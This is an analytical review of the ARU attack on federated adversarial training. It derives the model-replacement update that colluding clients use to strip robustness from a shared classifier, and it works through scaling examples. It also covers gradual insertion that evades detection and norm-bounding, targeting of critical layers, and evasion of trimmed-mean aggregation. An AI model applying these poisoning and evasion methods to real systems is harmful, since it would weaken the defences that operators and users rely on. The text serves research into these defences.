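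A hardened model seems to have more left to memorise than an ordinary one. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, compared with 86.03% after adversarial training with an $L_2$ budget of 1. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 95.25% to 81.62%. The paper presents evidence that robust training keeps a model from memorising some wrongly labelled images, and that this partly explains its lower clean accuracy. Once colluders stop hardening the model, it can fit the images it had not learned. This is consistent with the explanation by Kim and colleagues, though none of these experiments reproduces extraction itself.

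### Why the wrong labels do limited harm

Forgetting does not explain why clean accuracy stays as high as it does when up to half of the data has wrong labels. The closest evidence comes from machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) does this by fine-tuning the model on adversarial versions of those examples, labelled with the model's own wrong answers. This training data is much like the colluders', though the purpose is to protect privacy.

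They tested the effect of this data on an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier, using a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. Adding the adversarial versions to the full training set left accuracy on clean test images about the same. Training on only the adversarial versions, which all had wrong labels, lowered accuracy further, but the classifier was still noticeably accurate.

Accuracy fell much more when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues gave the altered images a wrong label other than the one the model had predicted. The same happened when they put the model's wrong answers on the original images, or on images altered by random noise of the same size. They explain that the model already classifies the altered car as a bird, so labelling it "bird" doesn't contradict what the model has learned. Fine-tuning mostly makes the model more confident in that answer and moves the boundary near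 that one image.

The same paper applies the method to adversarially trained classifiers, which are closer to the models colluders would start from. Fine-tuning on only the images to be forgotten and their adversarial versions gave a clean test accuracy of 79.74%, while including the rest of the training data gave 84.99%. A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten images had 81.72%. The three-point gain over retraining could mean that fine-tuning traded robustness for clean accuracy, but this is a guess because the table gives no robust accuracy.

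The alterations also differ in size. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues look for an adversarial example as close as possible to the original, because a small alteration keeps the change to the model local. The colluders in the ARU paper don't try to keep alterations small, and larger ones could do more damage to the rest of the model.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a deeper reason why wrongly labelled adversarial examples might preserve accuracy. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, written $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label, meaning that for some $\rho>0$

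$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst change within the budget, meaning that for some $\gamma>0$

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in S}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

A useful feature that fails this stricter test is a non-robust feature. An example could be a faint texture that is slightly more common in pictures of birds than in pictures of cars. Ordinary training teaches the model to use it because it improves accuracy, while adversarial training discourages the model from using it because an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change.

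To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD against an ordinary classifier to push CIFAR-10 photographs towards other classes, with an $L_2$ budget of only 0.5. They labelled each photograph with the class it had been pushed towards, so the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on this data and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3% when they had chosen the new classes at random and 43.7% when they had always replaced each class with the next one in a fixed order, compared with 10% for guessing.

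An altered image of a car labeled "bird" evidently contains real information about birds, in patterns that people don't notice. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that models trained on such images have good accuracy on normal test images.

This would explain how, in extraction, the colluders can remove robustness and keep much of the accuracy. Their altered images of cars still have the shape of a car, so training the model to label them "bird" makes it rely less on shape, which is hard for an attacker to change, and more on faint patterns that help it recognise real birds but that PGD can easily manipulate. Kim and colleagues do not make this connection, so it is an interpretation of their results.

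The theory also suggests why the clean rounds at the end of extraction do not restore robustness. Normal photographs contain non-robust features, and a model can reduce its clean loss by using them. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that mostly contained the features used by a robust model. Ordinary training on it produced a classifier with 48.20% robust accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 0.25, compared with 4.49% for ordinary training on normal photographs. So ordinary training need not destroy all robustness, but the colluders train on normal photographs.

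The analogy has a serious weakness, however, because colluders start with a robust classifier, whereas Ilyas and colleagues got their good results by altering photographs against a non-robust one. When they repeated the experiment with a robust classifier, accuracy on normal photographs fell from 63.3% to 25.2% for random classes and from 43.7% to 5.8% for the fixed order. In the fixed-order case, the new classifier had largely learned to swap the labels, and gave 65.5% of test photographs the label of the next class. A robust classifier relies little on non-robust features, so small changes aimed at it add few of them.

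By this reasoning, the colluders' first wrongly labelled photographs should harm clean accuracy the most. As the model loses robustness, later ones should contain more useful non-robust features. This might explain some of the clean accuracy lost in the 2023 experiment, although the limited data of five clients could too.

FakeNewsNet looks like an extreme case of the same problem. It has only two labels, so giving an article the wrong label is the same as a fixed swap between "true" and "false". A model that learns this swap from perturbed articles and the correct labels from clean ones could easily end up with the roughly 50% accuracy that Kim and colleagues observed.

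On the image datasets, colluders start with a trained model and use correctly labelled photographs as well as altered ones, unlike the classifiers in this experiment. They also label each altered photograph with the model's answer, whereas Ilyas and colleagues applied the chosen label even when the robust classifier had not changed its prediction. These differences probably make extraction less damaging to clean accuracy than the 5.8% suggests, but nobody has measured by how much.

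PGD also may not find the kind of adversarial example that this explanation requires. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples, which it calls adversarial bugs, exploit flaws in a model's boundaries without directly using non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that could not teach a new classifier anything useful about normal images. If the colluders' altered photographs were mostly of this kind, their labels would contain little real information about the classes, and the clean photographs and how little the model needs to change would have to explain the surviving accuracy.

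## How the non-robust model is inserted into the shared model

If the colluders simply upload their non-robust model $R$, the server's averaging dilutes it, and honest clients can soon reverse the small change that remains. Two groups showed in 2018 how a single client can overcome this dilution. Bhagoji and colleagues called their method explicit boosting. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called theirs model replacement, which is the method ARU uses.

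### Deriving the malicious update

The derivation starts from the FedAvg rule. Attacker $j$ wants the next global model to equal $R$, so it puts $R$ in place of $G^{t+1}$ and separates its own update from everyone else's:

$$R = G^t + \frac{1}{\gamma_j}\left(U_j^{t+1} - G^t\right) + \sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{\gamma_i}\left(U_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

Multiplying by $\gamma_j$ and solving for the attacker's upload gives

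$$U_j^{t+1} = \gamma_j\left(R - G^t\right) + G^t - \sum_{i\ne j}\frac{\gamma_j}{\gamma_i}\left(U_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The first term enlarges the step from $G^t$ to $R$ by exactly as much as averaging will shrink it. The sum at the end cancels the honest clients' contributions. Its factor $\gamma_j/\gamma_i$ accounts for differences in how much data clients have. When all clients have equal shares, this factor is 1, as in the equation Bagdasaryan and colleagues give for that case.

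The 2023 version of the ARU paper includes this factor, but in the 2025 version Kim and colleagues print $1/\gamma_i$ instead. With forty equal clients, that would cancel only a fortieth of the honest updates. It looks like a misprint, and it makes no difference to the attack because the attackers drop the whole sum. They have no way to compute it, since they don't see what the honest clients send in the same round. That leaves

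$$U_j^{t+1} \approx \gamma_j\left(R - G^t\right) + G^t$$

If the attacker sends this, the next global model is $R$ plus the honest clients' usual contribution for the round:

$$G^{t+1} = R + \sum_{i\ne j}\frac{1}{\gamma_i}\left(U_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The attack is therefore accurate only if the leftover sum is small. Kim and colleagues assume that every honest update is close to zero once the model has nearly converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues need only the total to be close to zero. They argue that late in training, honest updates largely cancel out because they mostly reflect quirks of each client's data. However, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that the updates did not cancel out in its experiments, so its attacker used an adjustable scaling factor between 1 and the number of clients instead of the full factor.

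Even a large leftover sum may not help the defenders much in the round of the attack. The honest clients computed their updates to improve $G^t$, before they had seen $R$, and those updates may not make $R$ more robust. The clients can only start to repair $R$ in the next round.

The attacker also needs to know $\gamma_j$, but it can count only its own training examples, not the other clients'. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising the scaling factor from round to round and testing each new global model for the backdoor. In ARU, the attacker could run PGD on each new global model and watch for a drop in robust accuracy.

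The factor doesn't have to be exact, at least for trigger backdoors. In one word-prediction task, full replacement required a factor of 100, but smaller factors also gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones left the model accurate on ordinary text. Factors larger than full replacement requires may be riskier for unhardening, since they would move the global model past $R$, where the attackers have not checked that it still classifies clean images well.

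Explicit boosting works in much the same way. The malicious client trains a copy of the global model on its chosen wrong labels and multiplies the resulting change by the reciprocal of its share, so one of ten equal clients multiplies by ten. This also ignores the other clients' updates, but Bhagoji and colleagues found the approximation good enough. After three rounds, their global model predicted the chosen wrong label with high confidence. They boost only the malicious part of an update, whereas model replacement boosts all of it, as does ARU, which multiplies the entire difference between $R$ and the global model.

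### One weight and forty clients

In a made-up example with a single weight, forty clients hold equal amounts of data, so every $\gamma_i$ is 40. The weight is 1.0 in the robust global model and 0.2 in $R$, and the honest clients leave it at 1.0.

A lone attacker must send $40 \times (0.2 - 1.0) + 1.0 = -31$. The server averages this with 39 values of 1.0 and gets 0.2, the value in $R$.

When there are several attackers, Kim and colleagues divide the scaling factor by the number of attackers, $N$. Each of five attackers then uses a factor of 8 and sends $-5.4$, and the average is again 0.2. The attackers have to coordinate, because if two of them sent honest updates in that round, the weight would fall only to 0.52.

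A value of $-5.4$ still stands out among values near 1.0. To be less conspicuous, the attackers can try to cover only a fraction $\beta$ of the distance in each round:

$$U_j^{t+1} = \beta\,\frac{\gamma_j}{N}\left(R - G^t\right) + G^t$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, each of the five attackers sends $-0.28$, and the average moves to 0.84, a fifth of the way to 0.2. In each later round, they cover a fifth of the remaining distance. If nothing counteracted this, the gap after 20 rounds would be $0.8^{20}$ of the original, or about 1%, and the weight would be about 0.21. The attackers do the same calculation for every weight in the network.

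### Replacing the model in one round

Kim and colleagues first tested the attack with $\beta = 1$, a single attacker and no defence at the server. The table compares the hardened model before the attack with the global model after it.

| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.427 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.415 | 0.389 | 0.106 | 0.004 |
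| CelebA | 0.809 | 0.822 | 0.516 | 0.001 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.728 | 0.786 | 0.380 | 0.056 |

Almost no robustness remained on the three image datasets. Clean accuracy rose on every dataset except CIFAR-100, where it fell by 2.6 points, a small drop compared with the standard deviation of about seven points across clients.

After the attack, the global model's scores are within 0.006 of those of a model trained by plain FedAvg, except for clean accuracy on CelebA, which is 0.822 after the attack and 0.801 for FedAvg. This is expected from the algebra, because the global model becomes a near copy of the attacker's $R$ if the honest updates are small, and $R$ was itself trained by FedAvg.

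As a test of insertion alone, the experiment supports the assumption that honest updates are small enough to ignore, at least for one round. If an attacker inserts an extracted model, the shared model should have roughly the same scores as the extracted one, including any clean accuracy lost during extraction.

### Replacing it gradually

One-shot replacement is easy to spot if the server can see individual updates, because a lone attacker among forty equal clients sends an update forty times as large as the difference between $R$ and the global model. Many industrial systems also cap the size of each client's contribution, which is called norm-bounding. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, consider this necessary against model replacement. Norm-bounding would force the attackers to use a small $\beta$ or recruit more clients.

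Researchers disagree about whether attacking in one round or over several is more realistic. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, and gradual poisoning over several rounds as realistic. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) calls the single-shot attack more pragmatic, because a repeated attack works only if the server keeps selecting the malicious clients, and their frequent presence might alert it. The answer probably depends on how often the same clients take part. If forty hospitals train a model together, every attacker can take part in every round, but a server choosing among millions of phones will rarely pick the same few twice.

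Gradual insertion also has a problem specific to unhardening. The derivation ignores the honest updates because they are small near convergence, but the global model is no longer near convergence for the honest clients once the attackers have moved it partway to $R$. Their adversarial examples then succeed more often, which raises their loss and makes their updates larger. These updates are also less likely to cancel out, since all the honest clients are trying to restore the same lost robustness.

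In the earlier example, if the honest clients together move the weight 5% of the way back to 1.0 in every round, while the attackers move it 20% of the way to 0.2, the weight settles at 0.36, where the two effects balance. If the attackers move it only 10% of the way per round, it settles at about 0.47. A more cautious attack is therefore slower and also ends up further from $R$. The 5% is invented, and robust accuracy doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the distance covered, so these numbers can't be used to predict how a real model would behave.

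A partial replacement also mixes two networks, and the mixture might have classified all inputs poorly. Before trying the attack, Kim and colleagues tested mixtures of hardened and FedAvg models and found that clean accuracy stayed high.

They then ran the gradual attack on all four datasets. For the two CIFAR datasets, they trained the hardened model for 150 rounds instead of 200 before the attack, because they expected real attackers to start before the model fully converged. Honest updates are usually larger at that stage, which makes the test harder in one respect.

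Without a defence at the server, the attack greatly reduced robust accuracy on every dataset within a few rounds. The honest clients evidently could not restore robustness as fast as the attackers removed it. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 0.79, close to the 0.805 of the fully trained hardened model. Kim and colleagues plot the fall in robustness but do not state the values in the text, so this result is less precise than the one-shot figures.

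Kim and colleagues also don't state where $R$ came from in the gradual experiments. They describe the global model drifting towards the FedAvg model, which suggests the attackers again had a ready-made one. Nothing in the paper confirms that colluders can extract a model and then insert it gradually while honest clients keep training.

An extracted model might be harder to use in a gradual attack, because the global model keeps changing and the colluders would be pulling it towards a replacement made from an older version. They could repeat the extraction from time to time, but each extraction takes several rounds of joint training.

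### After the attackers stop

If the attackers leave and the honest clients continue adversarial training, the model should regain some robustness. The threat is much more serious if this recovery is slow, but Kim and colleagues report no recovery curve. The closest evidence comes from studies of how long trigger backdoors persist.

An ordinary trigger backdoor fades after the attack. In the single-shot experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoor accuracy immediately reached almost 100% and then gradually declined. It declined faster when the attackers acted early in training, while the honest updates were still large, and the backdoor lasted much longer when the model had nearly converged before the attack.

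A backdoor for cars in front of striped walls worked better than one for green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that ordinary training is more likely to overwrite the green-car backdoor because green cars are more like the honest clients' photographs. By this reasoning, unhardening should fade especially fast, since honest clients in a hardened system constantly train on adversarial examples.

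Newer trigger backdoors last much longer, but the methods that make them last do not transfer easily to ARU. In a system without defences, the backdoor in *SPA* (2025) still worked more than 90% of the time for over 900 rounds after the attack. *SPA* attributes this to adding the backdoor as complementary knowledge that does not conflict with what honest clients teach the model. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds, and its backdoor remained stable for over 1,000 more, even with the FLAME defence in place. Its attackers keep adjusting the trigger and separate the backdoor from the main task.

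Unhardening can't avoid such a conflict. In *A3FL*, the attacker looks for a trigger that would still work if the global model were trained specifically to unlearn it. Unhardening can't use this method because it has no trigger to adjust.

Neurotoxin, another attack designed for durability, changes only weights that honest clients barely change. In a hardened system, honest adversarial training would presumably change back the weights that matter for robustness, so Neurotoxin would avoid those weights and might leave the robustness intact.

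The method of Wen and colleagues seems easier to adapt. Before sending an update, their attacker simulates several future rounds of honest training on its own data, then adjusts the update so that the backdoor will still work after those rounds. In one test, the attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500, on a server that used norm-bounding. At the end of training, 1,500 rounds later, backdoor accuracy was 60%, compared with 20% for the older attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

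An ARU attacker could instead simulate rounds of adversarial training and look for a non-robust model that regains robustness slowly. This would require a lot of computation, since every simulated training step would include a PGD attack. The search might also find little, because the simulated clients' training would work directly against the attacker's goal.

A backdoor inserted slowly can also last longer. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of attacks on federated surveillance systems, backdoor accuracy settled below 25% within 53 rounds after a continuous attack, but took 250 rounds to do so after a sparse and gradual one. Gradual ARU might likewise last longer than the one-shot version, although honest clients in that study were not training against the backdoor.

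The hardened CIFAR-10 model reached a robust accuracy of 0.427 in 200 rounds of training from scratch, which is a very rough guide to how quickly an unhardened model could recover. An unhardened model already classifies clean images well, so the honest clients would probably need fewer rounds to rebuild its robustness, unless their learning rate has fallen too far.

In the ARU set-up, clients generate new adversarial examples only every ten rounds, which could delay the start of the recovery. After a one-shot attack, they might train for several rounds on examples made against the old, robust model, and those examples may not target the new model's weaknesses well.

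*Beyond Traditional Threats* tests its backdoor immediately after a single-shot attack and again 40, 80 and 120 rounds later. Measuring robust accuracy on the same schedule would show how long an unhardened model stays vulnerable.

The attack can do harm even if the shared model recovers quickly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round, because somebody can exploit it during that time. If the attackers strike in the last round before the operator releases the model, honest clients have no chance to repair the model. Attackers may not know which round is the last, but they can repeat the attack whenever the server selects them.

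Operators may also stop adversarial training once the model is robust, because generating adversarial examples takes a lot of compute. If clients then keep updating the model with ordinary training, their updates will not restore its robustness after an attack, and the damage could last as long as the model is in use.

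## Where robustness sits in the model's weights

A gradual attack stays hidden only if mixtures of the robust model and its non-robust replacement still classify ordinary photographs well. Kim and colleagues therefore compared a robust model with one trained by plain FedAvg. They mixed the two models' weights, compared the outputs of each layer, and moved layers from one model to the other. They conclude that the models are highly similar and that a small subset of layers holds the robustness, but their results support the claim about similarity better than the claim about layers.

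### Mixing the weights

In a mixture, each weight is a weighted average of its values in the two models:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{FAT}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{FedAvg}}$$

The interpolated model is the hardened model at $\lambda=0$ and the FedAvg model at $\lambda=1$. Kim and colleagues measured robust and clean accuracy at points in between. On all four datasets, robust accuracy fell gradually as $\lambda$ rose, while clean accuracy stayed high.

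The gradual attack moves the global model along this line, so the plots give a rough forecast of the attack if $R$ is similar to the FedAvg model in the test.

The mixtures' success is somewhat surprising, because McMahan and colleagues found that two classifiers averaged poorly when they had started from different random weights. The FAT and FedAvg models may therefore share a starting point or part of their training, but Kim and colleagues do not state how they initialised them. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) relies on a shared starting point to make models mixable. It briefly fine-tunes copies of one robust classifier for different kinds of attack or for clean images, then interpolates between the copies.

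An extracted $R$ has this kind of history because the colluders make it from a recent global model. If they instead used a ready-made model from an unrelated training run, the mixtures might classify poorly and reveal the attack.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, studied models that definitely had separate histories. They trained one VGG network on CIFAR-10 normally and another adversarially, then connected them with a curve:

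$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The two networks' weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, are the fixed ends of the curve. Training adjusts a third set of weights, $\theta$, which bends the curve so that the networks along it have a low loss on clean images. Zhao and colleagues found no barrier in clean loss between the two ends, but the loss on adversarial examples rose to a peak between them. They made these examples with ten PGD steps and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

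This hill coincided with a higher top eigenvalue of the input Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the image changes. The networks in the middle had clean losses similar to those of the networks at the ends, but small changes to an image could raise their loss more.

*Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) found a similar problem when connecting two hardened networks, one trained against $L_\infty$ changes and the other against $L_2$ changes. A path trained only on clean images did not preserve robustness to both, so the path's training had to include adversarial examples.

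A hill in adversarial loss can be consistent with the gradual decline that Kim and colleagues found, because they measured accuracy, not loss, along a straight line. Robust accuracy at the FedAvg end of that line is 0.6% on CIFAR-10, so it can hardly dip lower along the way. Loss has no upper limit and can keep rising as a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

The hill in adversarial loss also wouldn't protect the shared model. It would obstruct training meant to lower this loss at every step, but attackers choose their weights directly and want the loss to be high. If their path crossed such a hill, the model would become highly vulnerable before it reached $R$.

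### Comparing the layers' outputs

A neural network's layers each turn one list of numbers into another. Kim and colleagues gave corresponding layers of the two models the same input, namely the output of the FedAvg model's previous layer. They then compared the resulting lists, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Most layers scored above 0.95. On CIFAR-10, the paper names two convolutional layers, features 1 and 17, as having low similarity, and infers that robustness is concentrated in such layers.

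Even with a similarity of 0.95, $a$ and $b$ differ by about 32% of their length if they are equally long. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so a layer whose outputs were all twice as large would have a similarity of 1. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) argues that standard and robust models have inherently different weight distributions whenever training takes adversarial examples into account. Both findings can be true, since layers with different weights can have similar outputs, but together they make "nearly the same model" too strong a description.

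Kim and colleagues also ran the same images through both models from beginning to end. Small differences in early layers accumulated, and by the later layers the models differed much more on adversarial images than on clean ones.

Some of this divergence is inevitable, because if an adversarial image fools one model and not the other, their outputs must differ by the last layer. The measurement also shows that the divergence builds up from small early differences. This fits earlier findings, reported in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), that adversarial perturbations tend to grow as they pass through successive layers.

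*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) neutralised the effects of an attack at chosen layers. Accuracy was high when this was done at the first layer alone, but stayed near zero when it was done only at the last layers.

Early layers also change most when single-step adversarial training fails. This method saves time by training against attacks that use one gradient step, but the model can suddenly become vulnerable to attacks with several steps. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* that the earlier layers became distorted sooner and more severely during this collapse, while the later ones were relatively insensitive.

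### Swapping five layers

Kim and colleagues tested whether the dissimilar layers hold the robustness by replacing 5 of the hardened MobileNetV2's 21 layers with the corresponding layers of the FedAvg model. They list these as layers 1, 2, 4, 14 and 17, but the same caption also includes "features.3", so it is unclear which layer the second one is. In the five-layer FakeNewsNet network, they replaced one linear layer.

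| Dataset | Clean, hardened | Clean, swapped | Robust, hardened | Robust, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.805 | 0.572 | 0.427 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.415 | 0.279 | 0.106 | 0.008 |
| CelebA | 0.809 | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.101 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.728 | 0.781 | 0.380 | 0.146 |

Robust accuracy fell sharply on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy also fell by 23 points, to far below that of either original model. The remaining layers had been trained alongside different layers, so the swap damaged the classifier as a whole, not just its robustness.

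This damage explains some of the lost robustness. Before the swap, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53% of clean accuracy. If that ratio had stayed the same, the drop in clean accuracy alone would have lowered robust accuracy to about 0.30. It fell to 0.083, so by this rough estimate general damage accounts for a little over a third of the drop.

CIFAR-100 has the same problem, and its hardened model was not very robust to begin with. CelebA gives clearer evidence, because robust accuracy fell by about 41 points and clean accuracy by only 4. On FakeNewsNet, replacing one layer raised clean accuracy almost exactly to FedAvg's 0.782 and removed more than half of the robust accuracy, but the network has only five layers, so one layer is a large part of it.

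Five of 21 layers may also be a larger part of MobileNetV2 than it sounds. If the numbers refer to blocks in the standard PyTorch version, each of these five "layers" contains several convolutions, and together they would hold more than a quarter of the network's weights, with most of those weights in block 17.

The experiment has no control in which five other layers are swapped, and it needs one because robustness may be easier to damage than clean accuracy in any layer. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) pruned a hardened ResNet-18 layer by layer and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial. If swapping any five layers of MobileNetV2 had a similar effect, we would learn little from the result about the five that Kim and colleagues chose.

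They also don't report the reverse swap, which would insert the hardened versions of the five layers into the FedAvg model. If these layers hold the robustness, that swap should make the model robust. If the model stayed vulnerable, the five layers would be necessary for robustness but not sufficient, which could be true of many other layers too.

The robustness that remained after the swap suggests that other layers also contribute. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the swapped models had robust accuracies of 8% and 10%, compared with less than 1% for the FedAvg models. On CIFAR-100, the swapped model was no more robust than the FedAvg model.

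### Robustness-critical layers

Another way to find important layers is to damage them on purpose. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, take one layer of a hardened network and look for the small change to its weights that does the most harm. They define the layer's module robust criticality as

$$\text{MRC}_i=\max_{\lVert\Delta\theta^{(i)}\rVert\le\epsilon\lVert\theta^{(i)}\rVert} \mathcal{R}(\theta+\Delta\theta)-\mathcal{R}(\theta)$$

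Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the loss on adversarial examples, and $\Delta\theta$ changes only layer $i$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the $L_2$ norm of the change can be at most a tenth of the norm of the layer's weights. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues create the adversarial examples once, against the original network, and keep them fixed during the search.

One test used a ResNet-18 with a robust accuracy of about 54% on CIFAR-10. The most damaging small change to the weights of one convolution near the end of the network reduced this by 53 points, to almost zero. For another convolution near the middle, the reduction was less than 3 points. Layers therefore differ greatly in how much harm a small change can do. The test does not show that the harm is specific to robustness, because a change this destructive might also ruin clean accuracy.

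Ordinary training was far less harmful. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned only the critical layer on clean photographs, robust accuracy fell from 53.63% to 52.48%, and when they fine-tuned all layers, it fell to 52.66%. So a layer can be very sensitive to a malicious change even if training it on clean data for ten epochs barely reduces the model's robustness.

Clean training alone removed little robustness here, which suggests that wrong labels may cause much of the robustness loss when colluders extract a non-robust model. But the learning rate started at 0.001, a tenth of the rate Kim and colleagues report for federated training, and clean training at a higher rate might remove more.

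Scores for single layers also do not predict what happens when several layers change. Fine-tuning only the least critical layer left robust accuracy at 53.65%, but fine-tuning the two least critical together reduced it to 52.47%. Zhu and colleagues point out that they calculated each score with all other layers held constant. Choosing layers by output similarity has the same limitation, because that method compares layers one at a time.

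The studies find that some layers matter more than others, but they differ on which ones. Shafahi and colleagues could retrain the final layers of a hardened network without losing robustness, whereas the most critical layer here is near the end. The two results could both hold if late layers tolerate training on clean data as long as earlier layers keep perturbations small, but an attacker can still ruin the late layers by choosing their weights.

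Robustness may also be concentrated within layers. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), 5% of a vision transformer's parameters received 67.7% of the gradient during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. These parameters could be spread over many layers, so this doesn't confirm that five layers matter most. The gradient also measures how strongly training pushes each parameter to change, and the parameters with the largest gradients aren't necessarily the ones the network's robustness depends on.

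The parts of the model that matter for robustness may also change with the task. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning pre-trained models. Small peripheral updates gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but updating the attention layers worked better on harder tasks such as Caltech-256. Layers found to be critical on one dataset may therefore not be critical on another.

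### Backdoor-critical layers

Research on trigger backdoors includes both tests that are missing from the ARU layer swap. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, describe how a malicious client can find the layers its backdoor needs:

1. It trains the global model on clean data to get a benign model, then trains that model further on data with the trigger to get a malicious one.
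2. It replaces one layer of the malicious model at a time with the benign version and measures how much backdoor accuracy falls.
3. Starting with the layer that caused the largest fall, it copies malicious layers into the benign model until the backdoor works about as well as in the malicious model.

In a five-layer network, attacking one fully connected layer was enough to plant the backdoor. Zhuang and colleagues also attacked larger networks through the layers critical to the backdoor and, as a control, through the same number of other layers. The server used FLAME, a defence that filters out unusual updates. In VGG19, backdoor accuracy was 84% with the critical layers and 3% with the others. In ResNet-18, it was 90% with the critical layers and 46% with the others, so the backdoor was much less confined to particular layers than in VGG19.

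The critical layers also shifted somewhat during training. When the attackers identified them only in the first round and reused that list, backdoor accuracy was just 37.9%. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) also swaps layers in both directions to find the critical ones.

These results make it plausible that a few layers can control a model's behaviour under attack. But robustness probably depends on more of the network than a trigger backdoor does, because a backdoored model only has to connect one pattern with one label, while a robust model has to withstand many possible changes to every image. Repeating the procedure with a hardened and an unhardened model, and measuring robust accuracy instead of backdoor accuracy, would test this.

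### Why small steps can go unnoticed

Attackers can unharden a model gradually even if its robustness is not concentrated in a few layers. If robust accuracy falls steadily along a line to $R$ while clean accuracy stays high, they can move the model to $R$ in many small steps. An operator who checks only clean accuracy would see little change at any step.

The individual updates are less certain to look normal. The server receives weights, which can be far apart even when layer outputs are similar. A small step for the global model can also require a large update from each attacker. With five attackers among forty equal clients and $\beta=0.2$, the global model moves a fifth of the way to $R$, but each attacker sends an update 1.6 times the difference between $R$ and the global model. With ten attackers among the forty and $\beta=0.1$, each sends only 0.4 times that difference.

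These updates would be hard to distinguish from honest ones if the difference were small compared with honest clients' usual updates. Kim and colleagues do not report this comparison. An extracted $R$ might have an advantage, since ten rounds of retraining may leave it closer to the global model than a separately trained FedAvg model would be.

If robustness depended mainly on a few layers, attackers could try to change only those. When Zhuang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on unevenly distributed data, FLAME accepted 93% of the malicious updates that targeted critical layers, but only about 6% of those that poisoned the whole network. Unhardening attackers could not just copy five layers from a FedAvg model, at least on CIFAR-10, because clean accuracy would fall to 0.572 and expose them. They would have to retrain those layers to fit the rest of the network. Knowing which layers matter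 could also help the server, and Kim and colleagues propose a defence that applies a stricter averaging rule to those layers.

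## How the attack fares against robust averaging

FedAvg lets a single client replace the shared model because the server averages in every value it receives, however extreme. Weighting clients differently would not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that as long as every client has some weight, one attacker who knows what the others send can make the average any value it chooses. To limit a malicious client's influence, the server has to ignore part of what it receives.

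Kim and colleagues tested ARU against two robust averaging rules, trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. Both stopped a single attacker. Several attackers working over many rounds got past trimmed mean, but in the reported CIFAR-10 results they always outnumbered the values that the server trimmed at each end, a case in which the rule has no guarantee.

### Trimmed mean, median, Krum and Bulyan

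Trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median treat each weight of the model separately. The server sorts the $n$ values that clients sent for that weight, from $w_{(1)}$, the smallest, to $w_{(n)}$, the largest. Trimmed mean discards $b$ values at each end and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} w_{(i)}$$

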